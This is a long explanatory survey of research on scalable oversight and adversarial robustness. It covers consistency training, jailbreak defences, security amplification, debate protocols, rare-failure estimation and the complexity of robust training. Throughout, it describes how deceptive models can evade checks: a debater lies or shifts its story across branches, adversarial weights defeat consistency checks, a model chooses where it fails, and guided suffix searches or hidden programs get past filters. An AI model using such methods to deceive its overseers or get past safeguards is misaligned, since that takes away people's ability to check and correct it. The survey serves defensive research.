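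Developers can also train a model to be consistent. UK AISI's research agenda *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* describes a method by Wen and colleagues (2025) that needs no human labels. It looks for a set of labels that has few logical contradictions and in which the model can predict each label from the others. According to UK AISI, the results nearly match those of training on supervised labels.

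This is evidence that pretrained models often contain the right answers in a form we can find by looking for consistent labels. But a false set of labels can also be consistent, so consistency doesn't guarantee truth. If we swap "true" and "false" throughout a set of arithmetic statements, each label is still predictable from the others, and a statement and its negation still get opposite labels. The method finds the true labels only if something in the model favours them.

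An attacker who controls the model could remove that advantage. UK AISI therefore lists as an open problem whether consistency training still works when the model's weights are adversarial to human values. AISI also notes that in earlier experiments, consistency methods often did not give a useful signal for reward models, which score a language model's replies during training.

Irpan and colleagues (2025) apply consistency training to jailbreaks. The known relation is that a request should get the same response whether or not it is wrapped in a jailbreak. The model's response to the plain request serves as the training target, so harm doesn't have to be defined separately for each wrapper. But if the model already complies with a plain harmful request, the training teaches it to comply with the wrapped version too. The training also gives no proof of robustness to wrappers that weren't in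 the training data. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, broke most of the published defences they tested.

### From a few questions to all of them

Each of these checks compares a few answers. This is easy for short problems, where a question has obvious variants such as its contrapositive ("if not B, then not A" for "if A, then B"). UK AISI says it is unknown whether consistency over any fixed-size set of problems is enough in practice to make a model consistent overall.

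The number of answers a checker must examine together to find a contradiction may depend on which questions it can ask. Suppose a model compares research proposals in pairs, and says that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Any two of these answers are compatible, but all three are not. In a similar loop of 1,000 proposals, the checker needs all 1,000 answers to find a contradiction. But if it can also ask the model to compare proposals that aren't next to each other in the loop, some set of three answers will always be contradictory.

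That group can be hard to find by random search. Suppose the model ranks 1,000 proposals correctly, except that it prefers the worst to the best when comparing them directly. Only 998 of the roughly 166 million groups of three then contain a contradiction, so a checker who picks groups at random would need about 166,000 tries on average. A checker who already suspects this answer can expose it immediately by having the model compare each of the two proposals with any third.

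If the model instead reverses two proposals that are next to each other in the true ranking, no third proposal can expose the mistake, because the result is a different but still consistent ranking.

Answers to open-ended questions can be related in many more ways than rankings can, and nobody has a complete list. Checking every group of questions quickly becomes impractical, since 1,000 questions form about 8 trillion groups of five. UK AISI points out that the model would have to discover for itself which other questions bear on a given answer. UK AISI suggests borrowing ideas from active learning, where an algorithm chooses the most informative questions to ask, and from adversarial games such as cross-examination in debate, where an opposing AI system searches for a question that exposes a contradiction.

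## Breaking a hard question into parts too simple to attack

It is probably easier to mislead someone with a ten-page argument than with a five-word question. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the work on backdoors described earlier, proposed a defence based on this difference. If a group could answer a long question while each member read only a small piece of it, a message that would mislead any one member who read all of it might fail to mislead the group.

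### Measuring security by the search for a bad input

Christiano suggests judging a system by how hard it is to find an input that makes it misbehave, rather than by how many such inputs exist. If finding a bad input takes an exponential amount of work, nobody will come across one in practice. Security amplification uses an existing system to build a new one whose bad inputs are many times harder to find.

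A vote among copies doesn't achieve this. If a model misbehaves at random on one run in a million, a majority of three copies misbehaves about three times in a trillion. But if ten copies read the same misleading argument, all ten are likely to accept it.

To compare attacks, Christiano defines the complexity of a question Q as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person would produce Q if asked to make up a question at random, by any method they like. With logarithms to base 2, a question of complexity 30 would come up about once in a billion tries. Christiano doubts that this is the right definition, but it is precise enough to state his argument.

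Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest message that makes any member misbehave. If the group can break any question down, step by step, into questions of complexity at most k_0, and k_0 is below k_A, then no member has to read anything complex enough to be an attack. If a group of well-behaved members also behaves well as a whole, attacking the group takes a more complex message than attacking a member. Developers could train a model to imitate the group, form a new group from copies of that model, and repeat. This could remove weaknesses inherited from people, but not those that the training introduces.

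A person who reads the whole question in order to split it has already read the attack. Christiano's first scheme, meta-execution, avoids this by hiding the contents from the members. One member might receive "a sentence made up of the list of words [x]", where [x] refers to something the member can ask about but doesn't see. Suppose every member misbehaves on reading a certain three-word phrase. Different members could handle the three words, while others worked only with descriptions such as "the claim that [x] has property [y]", so perhaps nobody would read the whole phrase.

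### When a piece is simpler than the whole

A short question can still be complex in Christiano's sense if few people would think to ask it. "When did [a] happen?" is simple because it comes up in answering many questions, such as whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu.

Suppose that answering any question involves N subquestions, and that half the time, the person making up questions thinks of a question and then picks one of its subquestions at random. The probability of a subquestion is then at least 1/(2N) times the total probability of all the questions that lead to it. The subquestion is therefore no more complex than the original question if the original makes up at most 1/(2N) of that total. With N = 16, that share is 1/32, so the subquestion must leave out at least 5 bits of information about the original.

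Researchers could partly test whether simple questions are safe. Christiano estimates that ten people writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year. If they looked for troublesome questions, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by choosing questions at random, so a project could be as informative as testing 100 million random questions. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions contain no attack on a careful person, but would not assume this of 10^30 questions.

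Those numbers correspond to complexities of about 27 and 100 bits. Twenty-seven bits is very little, since two random tokens from the vocabulary mentioned earlier take 34, although ordinary words take fewer bits because they are more predictable. A test of 100 million random questions would miss any particular 27-bit question nearly half the time.

### How fast the pieces must shrink

Suppose a question has complexity 1,024 and the members can safely handle 16. If each step splits a question into two pieces of half the complexity, reaching 16 takes six steps and produces 64 pieces. If each piece keeps 90% of the complexity, it takes 40 steps and produces about a trillion pieces. If each piece is only one unit less complex than the question it came from, it takes 1,008 steps and produces 2^1008 pieces, a number with 304 digits.

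When the pieces shrink by a fixed percentage at each step, their number grows polynomially with the complexity of the original question. If each piece is half as complex as the question it came from, the number grows in direct proportion, and if each is 90% as complex, it grows roughly as the 6.6th power. When the pieces shrink by a fixed amount instead, their number grows exponentially. Christiano's argument requires the pieces to be simpler, but doesn't establish how much simpler. Training a model to imitate the group after each round could replace many pieces with a single run of that model, but a proof of robustness would then have to cover the training as well.

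### Harmless steps with a harmful result

Some skills may be impossible to split into simpler parts. People who learned French from examples can often translate a sentence without being able to explain how. A group whose members each saw one word would translate badly, and after several rounds of splitting it might be able to do no more than suggest using a dictionary. Christiano accepts such losses if enough copies of a member with these limits could still solve arbitrarily difficult problems together. He calls this property universality, and whether it holds is an open question.

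Another objection is that a group can do harm even if every member behaves well. Members who can follow references and update stored values can together run any computer program, so an attacker can hide a program in a question. One member follows the harmless instruction "if the symbol is 1, write 0 and move right", the next carries out a similar step, and the group's final answer is whatever the attacker's program computes. Attackers already exploit ordinary software this way, by chaining harmless fragments of its code. Members who see less of the input are also less likely to notice the attack.

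The assumption that a group behaves well if each of its members does therefore needs its own proof, which nobody has found. Christiano later wrote that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still considered the general approach plausible.

### Following one branch in a debate

Debate between AI systems also breaks a question into pieces, but a person has to judge only one of them. One system, usually called Alice, answers the question and supports its answer with subclaims. The other, Bob, disputes one of these, and Alice supports it with smaller subclaims. This repeats until the disputed subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge. With two subclaims at each of six steps, the person judges one piece instead of 64. If each step removes only one unit of complexity, the debate takes 1,008 steps, while a full breakdown would produce 2^1008 pieces. But at every step, Bob has to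 know which subclaim is false.

Alice can also cheat by changing her story. Suppose her argument that a bridge is safe uses the bridge's maximum load in two places. She says 40 tonnes if Bob disputes the first and 60 if he disputes the second. The judge follows only one branch and never sees the contradiction.

Cross-examination, which AISI credits to Barnes and Christiano (2020), is designed to prevent this. Bob can question a saved copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no record of what came later, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the branch Bob chose. Alice's answers therefore have to be consistent across branches.

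Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prove how much a similar method can achieve with one untrusted model and no honest opponent. The checker restores the model to a saved state before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. The proof covers calculations that combine many human judgments and give the same result even if up to a share ε of those judgments change. To support a false result, the model must misreport more than a share ε of the judgments, so the checker can find a misreported one by random sampling. If ε is 10%, a sample of 44 judgments includes a misreported one at least 99% of the time, whether there are a thousand judgments or a billion.

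The checker also has to confirm that the reported judgments lead to the claimed result, and the method does this without repeating the calculation. In a test that replaced the human judge with an image classifier, the checker typically needed about 76 judgments, even for a calculation that used 67 million. The checker must process the full description of the calculation once in advance. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the checker doesn't reset.

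### When nobody can find the false step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem, which Beth Barnes identified in 2020. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Bob can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but to know which range to dispute he would have to find a factor, and no known method does that efficiently. If he guesses between two ranges at each of six steps, he has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching the false claim.

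In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. Alice gains only if she named the right direction, and her gain is proportional to Bob's error. If one of ten ranges contains a factor and neither side knows which, Bob can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice will usually pick a range where he is off by only 10 percentage points. After another such split, he will usually be off by only one point.

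The main theorem limits what Alice can gain by lying. After d steps, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where ρ measures how fragile her argument is. If she answers only a share P of questions correctly, some Bob can keep her average earnings at or below P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a margin of error. If η is small enough, she earns the most by answering correctly.

Bob needs at most on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² computation steps, each of which may include a run of Alice. The number of subclaims at each step of the argument is q, and the length of the question in bits is n. Raising q from 2 to 10 increases the factor q·2^(3q) from 128 to about 11 billion, so the method suits only arguments that split into a few subclaims at a time.

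Suppose each claim depends on a majority of five subclaims, all of them true, and the debate has six steps. To guarantee that Alice is right on 95% of questions, the formula allows Bob about 75 trillion steps per bit of the question, up to a constant factor. A much smaller Bob may be enough, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also proves only that a suitable Bob exists, because the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports experiments in which training didn't find the honest strategies. The debaters learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stopped conveying useful information.

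### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most e, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρe. A lower ρ is better.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the result. If each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of this is about 1 in 5,000. If the errors can coincide, for example because the studies share faulty data, the chance can be as high as 39%. The definition allows for such coincidences, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

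The first version of the theory instead made arguments stable by taking majority votes over independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* stresses that calls to the judge can't verify that the evidence is independent. The first version's main theorem also mishandled stability, an error that a corrected version fixed in July 2026.

An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has ρ = 100, and many mathematical proofs are like this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a program check the parts of an argument that have this form. AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one fragile step, such as interpreting the question, where a mistake invalidates every later step. Prover-estimator debate rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct, so the defender gives up some true answers for safety.

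### Right on average, wrong where it matters

Prover-estimator debate guarantees that, once training has reached an equilibrium, Alice is right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions from a fixed distribution. With ε = 0.1%, she may be wrong on up to five questions in 1,000, and an attacker who finds those questions can choose to ask only them.

UK AISI regards it as the worst case for safety if a sufficiently advanced model can control where it fails. A system that carries out a million research tasks under this guarantee could get 5,000 wrong, including all those that decide whether its successor is safe to release. For linear functions, a defender could use random inputs to turn average accuracy into accuracy on every input, but nobody knows how to do that for ordinary questions.

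*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for each question. Alice states an answer to every subclaim, and Bob calculates how fragile her argument is. If the fragility exceeds an agreed limit ρ, she loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. If Alice's main claim is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, and over d steps he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. He needs to understand only the structure of the argument, so he can do this without knowing where the flaw is.

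Suppose Alice falsely claims that 66 of 99 studies support her. At least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob finds a false one just over a quarter of the time. With ρ = 4 and six steps, about 19,000 debates are enough to catch a false answer with 99% probability. Judging every piece would take nearly a trillion judgments (99^6).

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if the only way to learn what people would say is to ask them. When the final questions are all different, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d human judgments. If a claim rests on two subclaims that must both be true, ρ is 2. Six steps then require on the order of 64 judgments, as many as there are pieces, and 1,008 steps again require about 2^1008. So when Bob can't tell where the flaw is, debate saves work only if the argument has more evidence than it needs.

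### Questions that people get wrong

These proofs treat the person's final judgment as correct by definition. An attacker can therefore try to steer the debate towards questions that people reliably get wrong. Asking more people doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

In a post on systematic human error, UK AISI suggests assuming instead that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but that we don't know which ones. Bob may then replace the judge's answers to any set of questions up to that size. If Alice still wins, no set of human errors that small could have caused her win.

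The set is far too large to write down, so the protocol uses a saved copy of Bob to decide whether each question belongs to it. As in cross-examination, the protocol resets the copy each time to keep its decisions consistent. The defender can check the set's size by asking the copy about random questions, much as in the test for linear functions described earlier.

The result depends on which questions the defender samples. People may be wrong about only one everyday question in 1,000, but trained debaters could end every debate on one of the questions people get wrong. The defender could sample from the questions that debates produce, but would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong about these unusual questions.

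Bob's power to replace answers can also defeat true claims. The questions relevant to a narrow topic may make up less than a share ε of the total, in which case Bob can replace the answers to all of them. Choosing ε is also difficult, because many questions have no known correct answers to compare with people's. One suggestion in the discussion of the post is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. That would set ε by how much usefulness developers are willing to lose, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

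By Christiano's definition, a question is more complex the less likely a well-meaning person is to think of it. A final question of only a few words may be so complex that such a person would never think of it in 10^30 tries. None of these debate protocols limits this kind of complexity, so a short final question may still be an attack on the judge.

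## What the defence must spend against an attacker with more computing power

Even if some inputs make a model fail, an attacker still has to find one. A defender who can't rule out every failure can try to make the search require more computation than the attacker has. How much computation the defender needs for this depends on how the attacker searches and on whether the defender works before or after the input arrives.

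### Testing at random

The simplest way to find out how long a random search would take is to run one. If a model fails on a share p of the prompts from some source, the chance that n random prompts from that source all pass is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. If 3 million random prompts all pass, a defender can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one in a million prompts from that source.

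A defender who runs about 3 billion tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion. But if the rate is just below that, an attacker who makes a billion random tries still has a 63% chance of success. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defender has to show that the rate is below one in 100 billion, which takes about 300 billion tests without a failure, or 300 for every try the attacker makes.

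A guided search needs far fewer tries than random testing. Suppose one 20-token suffix in 10^30 makes a model comply with a harmful request. Three billion random tests will almost certainly miss them all. GCG, the suffix-search algorithm described earlier, may still find one, because it uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace and keeps the replacements that bring the model closer to complying. Random tests that find no failures therefore put no limit on what such a search can find.

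### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, is looking for ways to estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. A "failure" meant that the model's top prediction was one arbitrarily chosen token.

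The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to measure each token's true rate, and picked tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion runs. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost never produce the token.

One group of methods uses importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs likely to cause the failure and then corrects for oversampling them. Suppose a model fails exactly when the last token is a token that normally appears there once in a million inputs. If the tester puts that token in half of the samples, half of them fail. Counting each failure as two millionths of a failure gives the true rate of one in a million.

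The other group, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the failure, so it doesn't need to find a failing input. One version splits each record into two parts and assumes they vary independently. Any first part can then be paired with any second part, so 65,536 records give about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

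Both groups of methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find failing inputs, just as the attacker does, so it is likely to miss failures that are hard to find. Extrapolation might catch some of those, but only if its assumptions hold in the rare cases that matter. A hidden trigger could make the two parts vary together in a way that never shows up on ordinary inputs.

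*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If an input must pass nine levels to cause a failure, and a tenth of the inputs that reach each level pass it, the failure rate is one in a billion, but the pass rate at each level is easy to measure. This works when some inputs come closer to failure than others. It wouldn't help with the lock described earlier, where a wrong code gives no sign of how close it is to the right one.

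ARC's latest method, described in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), uses no samples. It starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer of the network changes that distribution. It summarises the distribution by its averages, its covariances and, where more accuracy is needed, further numbers that measure how far it departs from a bell curve.

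For networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and n neurons in each layer, the method provably reaches any sufficiently high accuracy with about n times less computation than sampling. The proof assumes that the neurons compute polynomials. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer.

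These networks were untrained, and their inputs were Gaussian noise. Training creates structure in the weights that can make such calculations badly wrong. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by an ARC researcher, describes a plan to record this structure as it forms during training and use it to correct the estimate. Studying only the finished weights might be hopeless, because obfuscation could hide what they compute, as in the backdoor game described earlier. The post acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of using structure in this way. ARC has also done little work on realistic inputs, such as chatbot prompts.

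Even a perfect estimate, like the average-case bounds described earlier, wouldn't limit what a guided attacker can find. To address this, ARC proposes training the model until the estimate is very low. Wu and Hilton describe this as a generalisation of adversarial training, where developers train a model on attacks they have already found. If the estimate also counts failures that nobody has found, training could remove those too.

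### Why robust training can be harder than attacking

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ask whether attackers have an advantage because their problem is easier than the defender's. They compare the two using complexity classes, which group problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with their size.

A problem is in the class NP if someone can check a proposed solution quickly (in polynomial time). An attacker looks for an input x′ within distance ε of x that gets a different label. This problem is in NP because running the classifier once shows whether a proposed x′ works. Marro and Lombardi proved that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so it is as hard as any problem in NP. Their proof extends the hardness result for verification mentioned earlier.

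In robust training, the developer wants weights that give every x′ within ε of x the same label as x. Checking proposed weights requires showing that no attack on them exists, which is itself a hard problem. Questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" belong to Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Suppose the weights and the input are each 20 bits long. An attacker can try every input in about a million runs. A developer who tests every set of weights on every input may need about a trillion runs.

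Marro and Lombardi proved that robust training is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if the developer has to protect only one input. Most complexity theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly harder than NP. If so, even a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly would have no polynomial-time method for robust training that always works.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that this helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. They also point out that an attacker can study the finished model and concentrate on one input at a time, while the developer has to protect many inputs without losing accuracy.

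But these are worst-case results for networks built from logic puzzles. Attackers routinely fool real classifiers even though finding an attack is NP-complete, so the worst-case hardness of robust training may not be a good guide to practice either. The hardness result for training also depends on limiting which weights the developer may use. Without limits, the developer could set every weight to zero, which would make the network robust but useless. Lipschitz networks avoid the nested search, but they lose accuracy.

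### Attacking each input as it arrives

In Marro and Lombardi's defence, Counter-Attack, the defender runs an exact attack on each input when it arrives. An exact attack always finds a differently labelled input within ε if one exists. If the attack succeeds, the defender abstains.

Suppose an attacker starts with a picture x that the model labels "dog" and changes it by at most ε to get a picture x′ that the model labels "cat". Distance is symmetric, so x is also within ε of x′. When the defender receives x′, it runs its own attack, finds x or another nearby picture with a different label, and abstains. So no attack of size ε or less can cause a wrong answer on a picture that the model originally labelled correctly.

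To succeed with a larger change, the attacker has to find an x′ that shares the same wrong label with all its neighbours within ε. Marro and Lombardi proved that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, whereas the defender's check is only NP-hard. The attacker now has to solve the kind of nested search that the developer had to solve in robust training.

This advantage again holds only in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool when the attacker can change the input by much more than ε. The defender also has to run the exact verification described earlier on every input, including unaltered ones.

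A fragile model would also make the defender abstain often. With the narrower CIFAR-10 network trained for an L∞ distance of 2/255 in the 2026 verification competition, and the same verifier and time limit, Counter-Attack would abstain on at least 17.5% of honest images. The network labelled these images correctly, but the verifier didn't certify them.

A defender could save computation by using a heuristic attack to search for nearby adversarial inputs. Such an attack is fast but can miss some of them, so the defender would no longer have a proof of robustness.

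To see how much a heuristic attack misses, Marro and Lombardi took about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained nine small networks for each dataset, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For each image and network, they tried six attacks and random noise, and kept the closest adversarial input they found. They then used a mixed-integer solver to find the true distance to the nearest adversarial input. This took about 45,000 core-hours in total, or roughly one for each image-network pair.

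On average, the heuristic distances were 4.1% too long on MNIST and 2.2% too long on CIFAR-10. A lighter version, which took about eight hours on one ordinary computer with a graphics card, did about as well. The errors were so regular that a linear correction accounted for about 99% of the variation in the true distances. Marro and Lombardi released the adversarial inputs as a data set, UG100, so that researchers can compare new attacks with the true optimum.

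These results are encouraging for measuring the robustness of small networks on ordinary images. However, the networks weren't very accurate, and the CIFAR-10 networks with standard training labelled at most 56% of images correctly. The analysis also leaves out about 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases because the solver couldn't find the exact distance, and those may have been the hardest. No one chose the images to mislead the heuristic attacks, but an attacker who knows which attacks the defender runs can search for an input on which all of them fail.

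### Detecting an attack or answering correctly anyway

Counter-Attack only determines whether to use the model's answer. A defender could instead use the extra computation to find a better answer. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) defines both approaches as a game in which the defender trains a model f, the attacker studies it and submits an input x, and the defender responds.

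In defence by detection, the defender must flag an input x whenever f(x) is wrong. In defence by mitigation, the defender may compute a new answer, but must either answer correctly or flag x. Under both definitions, the defender may flag honest inputs only rarely and may fail with a small probability. Erase-and-check is a form of detection, while correcting a linear function from its values at random points is a form of mitigation.

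Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a classification task allows detection exactly when it allows mitigation. A defender who can detect attacks can return f(x) whenever x isn't flagged. A defender who can mitigate them can compute a new answer and flag x if that answer differs from f(x). Each input has only one correct label, so the two answers differ whenever f is wrong and the new answer is right.

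This comparison doesn't work when a question has many correct answers. Two good models asked for a poem will almost always write different ones, so a defender who flags every difference would flag nearly every honest request of this kind.

Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task of this kind where mitigation is possible but detection isn't. Its questions have levels of difficulty, and a model needs about k training examples to answer questions at level k. A correct answer to a level-k question is itself a question, at level k + √k or higher. The attacker can therefore keep feeding the model's answers back to it as new questions, and needs on the order of √K steps to reach one that a model trained on K examples can't answer.

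The attacker's questions are encrypted, so the defender can't see how difficult they are or tell them apart from honest encrypted questions. The defender therefore can't detect the attack, even with many more examples than were used in training. But the encryption allows calculations on data without decrypting it, so the defender can produce a valid answer without learning the question's difficulty. This takes about √K new examples, where K is the number used in training, or on the order of 1,000 for a model trained on a million.

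This task was designed for the proof and depends on several strong cryptographic assumptions. The proof shows that a defender may be able to answer safely even when it can't recognise an attack, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks of ordinary language models have this property.

Gluch and Goldwasser also compare attackers and defenders by the size of their programs. Take a classification task that a model can learn, and suppose each side may use any program much smaller than √S. In this game, each side has a nearly best strategy that mixes so few of these programs that a single program of about size S can carry it out. So some attacker of about size S can fool every defender much smaller than √S, or some defender of about size S can withstand every attacker much smaller than √S, or both. If S is a trillion, the weaker side's programs must be much smaller than a million.

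The result doesn't determine which of these cases holds for a given task. In the first case, a defender would need at least roughly the square root of the attacker's resources to have any chance. In the second, a defence exists but may need the square of the attacker's resources.

### Relying on problems that attackers can't solve

Cryptographers have a more efficient way to increase the computation an attacker needs. A digital signature is a tag that only someone with a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Adding one bit to the key doubles the number of guesses needed to find it by trial and error, but hardly slows down the check.

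In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2020) used signatures to construct classification tasks in which no classifier is robust against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but some classifiers withstand every attacker limited to polynomial time. Marro and Lombardi explain that to fool such a classifier, the attacker would have to supply a valid signature for the altered input.

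This works only if someone trustworthy signs the honest inputs. A security camera could sign its pictures, which would stop an attacker from altering them on the way to the classifier, but not from putting a sticker on the object in front of the camera. A chatbot has to accept text from anyone, and a signature can prove who wrote a prompt but not that the prompt is harmless.

Hard problems can also help the attacker. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that an input filter with much less computing time than the model it guards can't always tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that this result applies to specially constructed models and doesn't show that every deployed model is vulnerable.

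### What the NIST article proves

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". If this were true, no amount of computation would be enough for a complete defence.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) gives the proof, which adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The proof concerns the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits", which means that the Kolmogorov complexity of x is greater than n. For any n, the statement is true of infinitely many prompts, because only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter.

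Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt. A program could then search all prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof, and output the prompt it is about. The program contains the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits (about 20 if n is a million), and a fixed amount of other code. For large enough n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program this short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify such a proof for any prompt.

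The argument shows that some true statements about prompts have no proof, but these statements concern the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful or gets past a filter. A filter can block a prompt without proving anything about its complexity, and Vassilev takes x from the set of prompts that the policy blocks. A filter that refuses everything is useless, but it is a finite set of guardrails that no prompt can evade. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the conclusion that NIST announced.

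That conclusion may still be true of useful filters. Vassilev gives examples of harmful requests hidden in a poem, a role-play or an ambiguous sentence, and no list of rules is likely to anticipate every wording. But this is a practical argument, and we can't use it to estimate how long an attacker would need to find a wording that works.

NIST recommends that developers keep attacking their own systems, update the guardrails when they find a weakness, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice doesn't depend on the theorem. The aim is to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have.

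### More time to think, and more work for experts

One way to use more computation for defence is to let a model reason for longer before it answers, an approach with some theoretical support. In a version of Gluch and Goldwasser's task that measures computing time instead of examples, an attacker can defeat any fixed model trained with computing time S, as long as running the model doesn't take too much computation. A defender who uses about √S more computing time after the question arrives can still answer correctly.

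Gluch and Goldwasser also summarise experimental results. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that more reasoning time made models more robust to many kinds of attack. The exceptions included attacks that shortened or diverted the model's reasoning, and requests where the policy was ambiguous. Tong Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit depends on hiding the reasoning from the attacker, and that more reasoning can make models less robust when it is visible. One possible explanation is that a longer text is more likely to contain something harmful.

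McDonald and colleagues (2026) found that extra reasoning helps mainly against inputs that the model's training has already made it robust to. Similarly, when Croce and colleagues (2022) used adaptive attacks to test image classifier defences that do extra computation on each input, none improved on ordinary defences. Longer reasoning may be a useful extra protection, but these experiments don't establish how much of it a defender would need against a stronger attacker.

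Another measure of a defence is how long experts need to break it. The UK AI Security Institute has specialists look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it reported that it had found such jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that the time needed had risen from minutes to hours between two models released six months apart.

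This is evidence that developers can make attacks take more effort, at least in the areas they protect most heavily. Like any test with particular attackers, it gives only an upper limit on the effort required, because someone with a better method or more computing power might be faster. Attackers can also share a working jailbreak. If one takes 100 hours to find and 10,000 people use it, that is 36 seconds of work per person.
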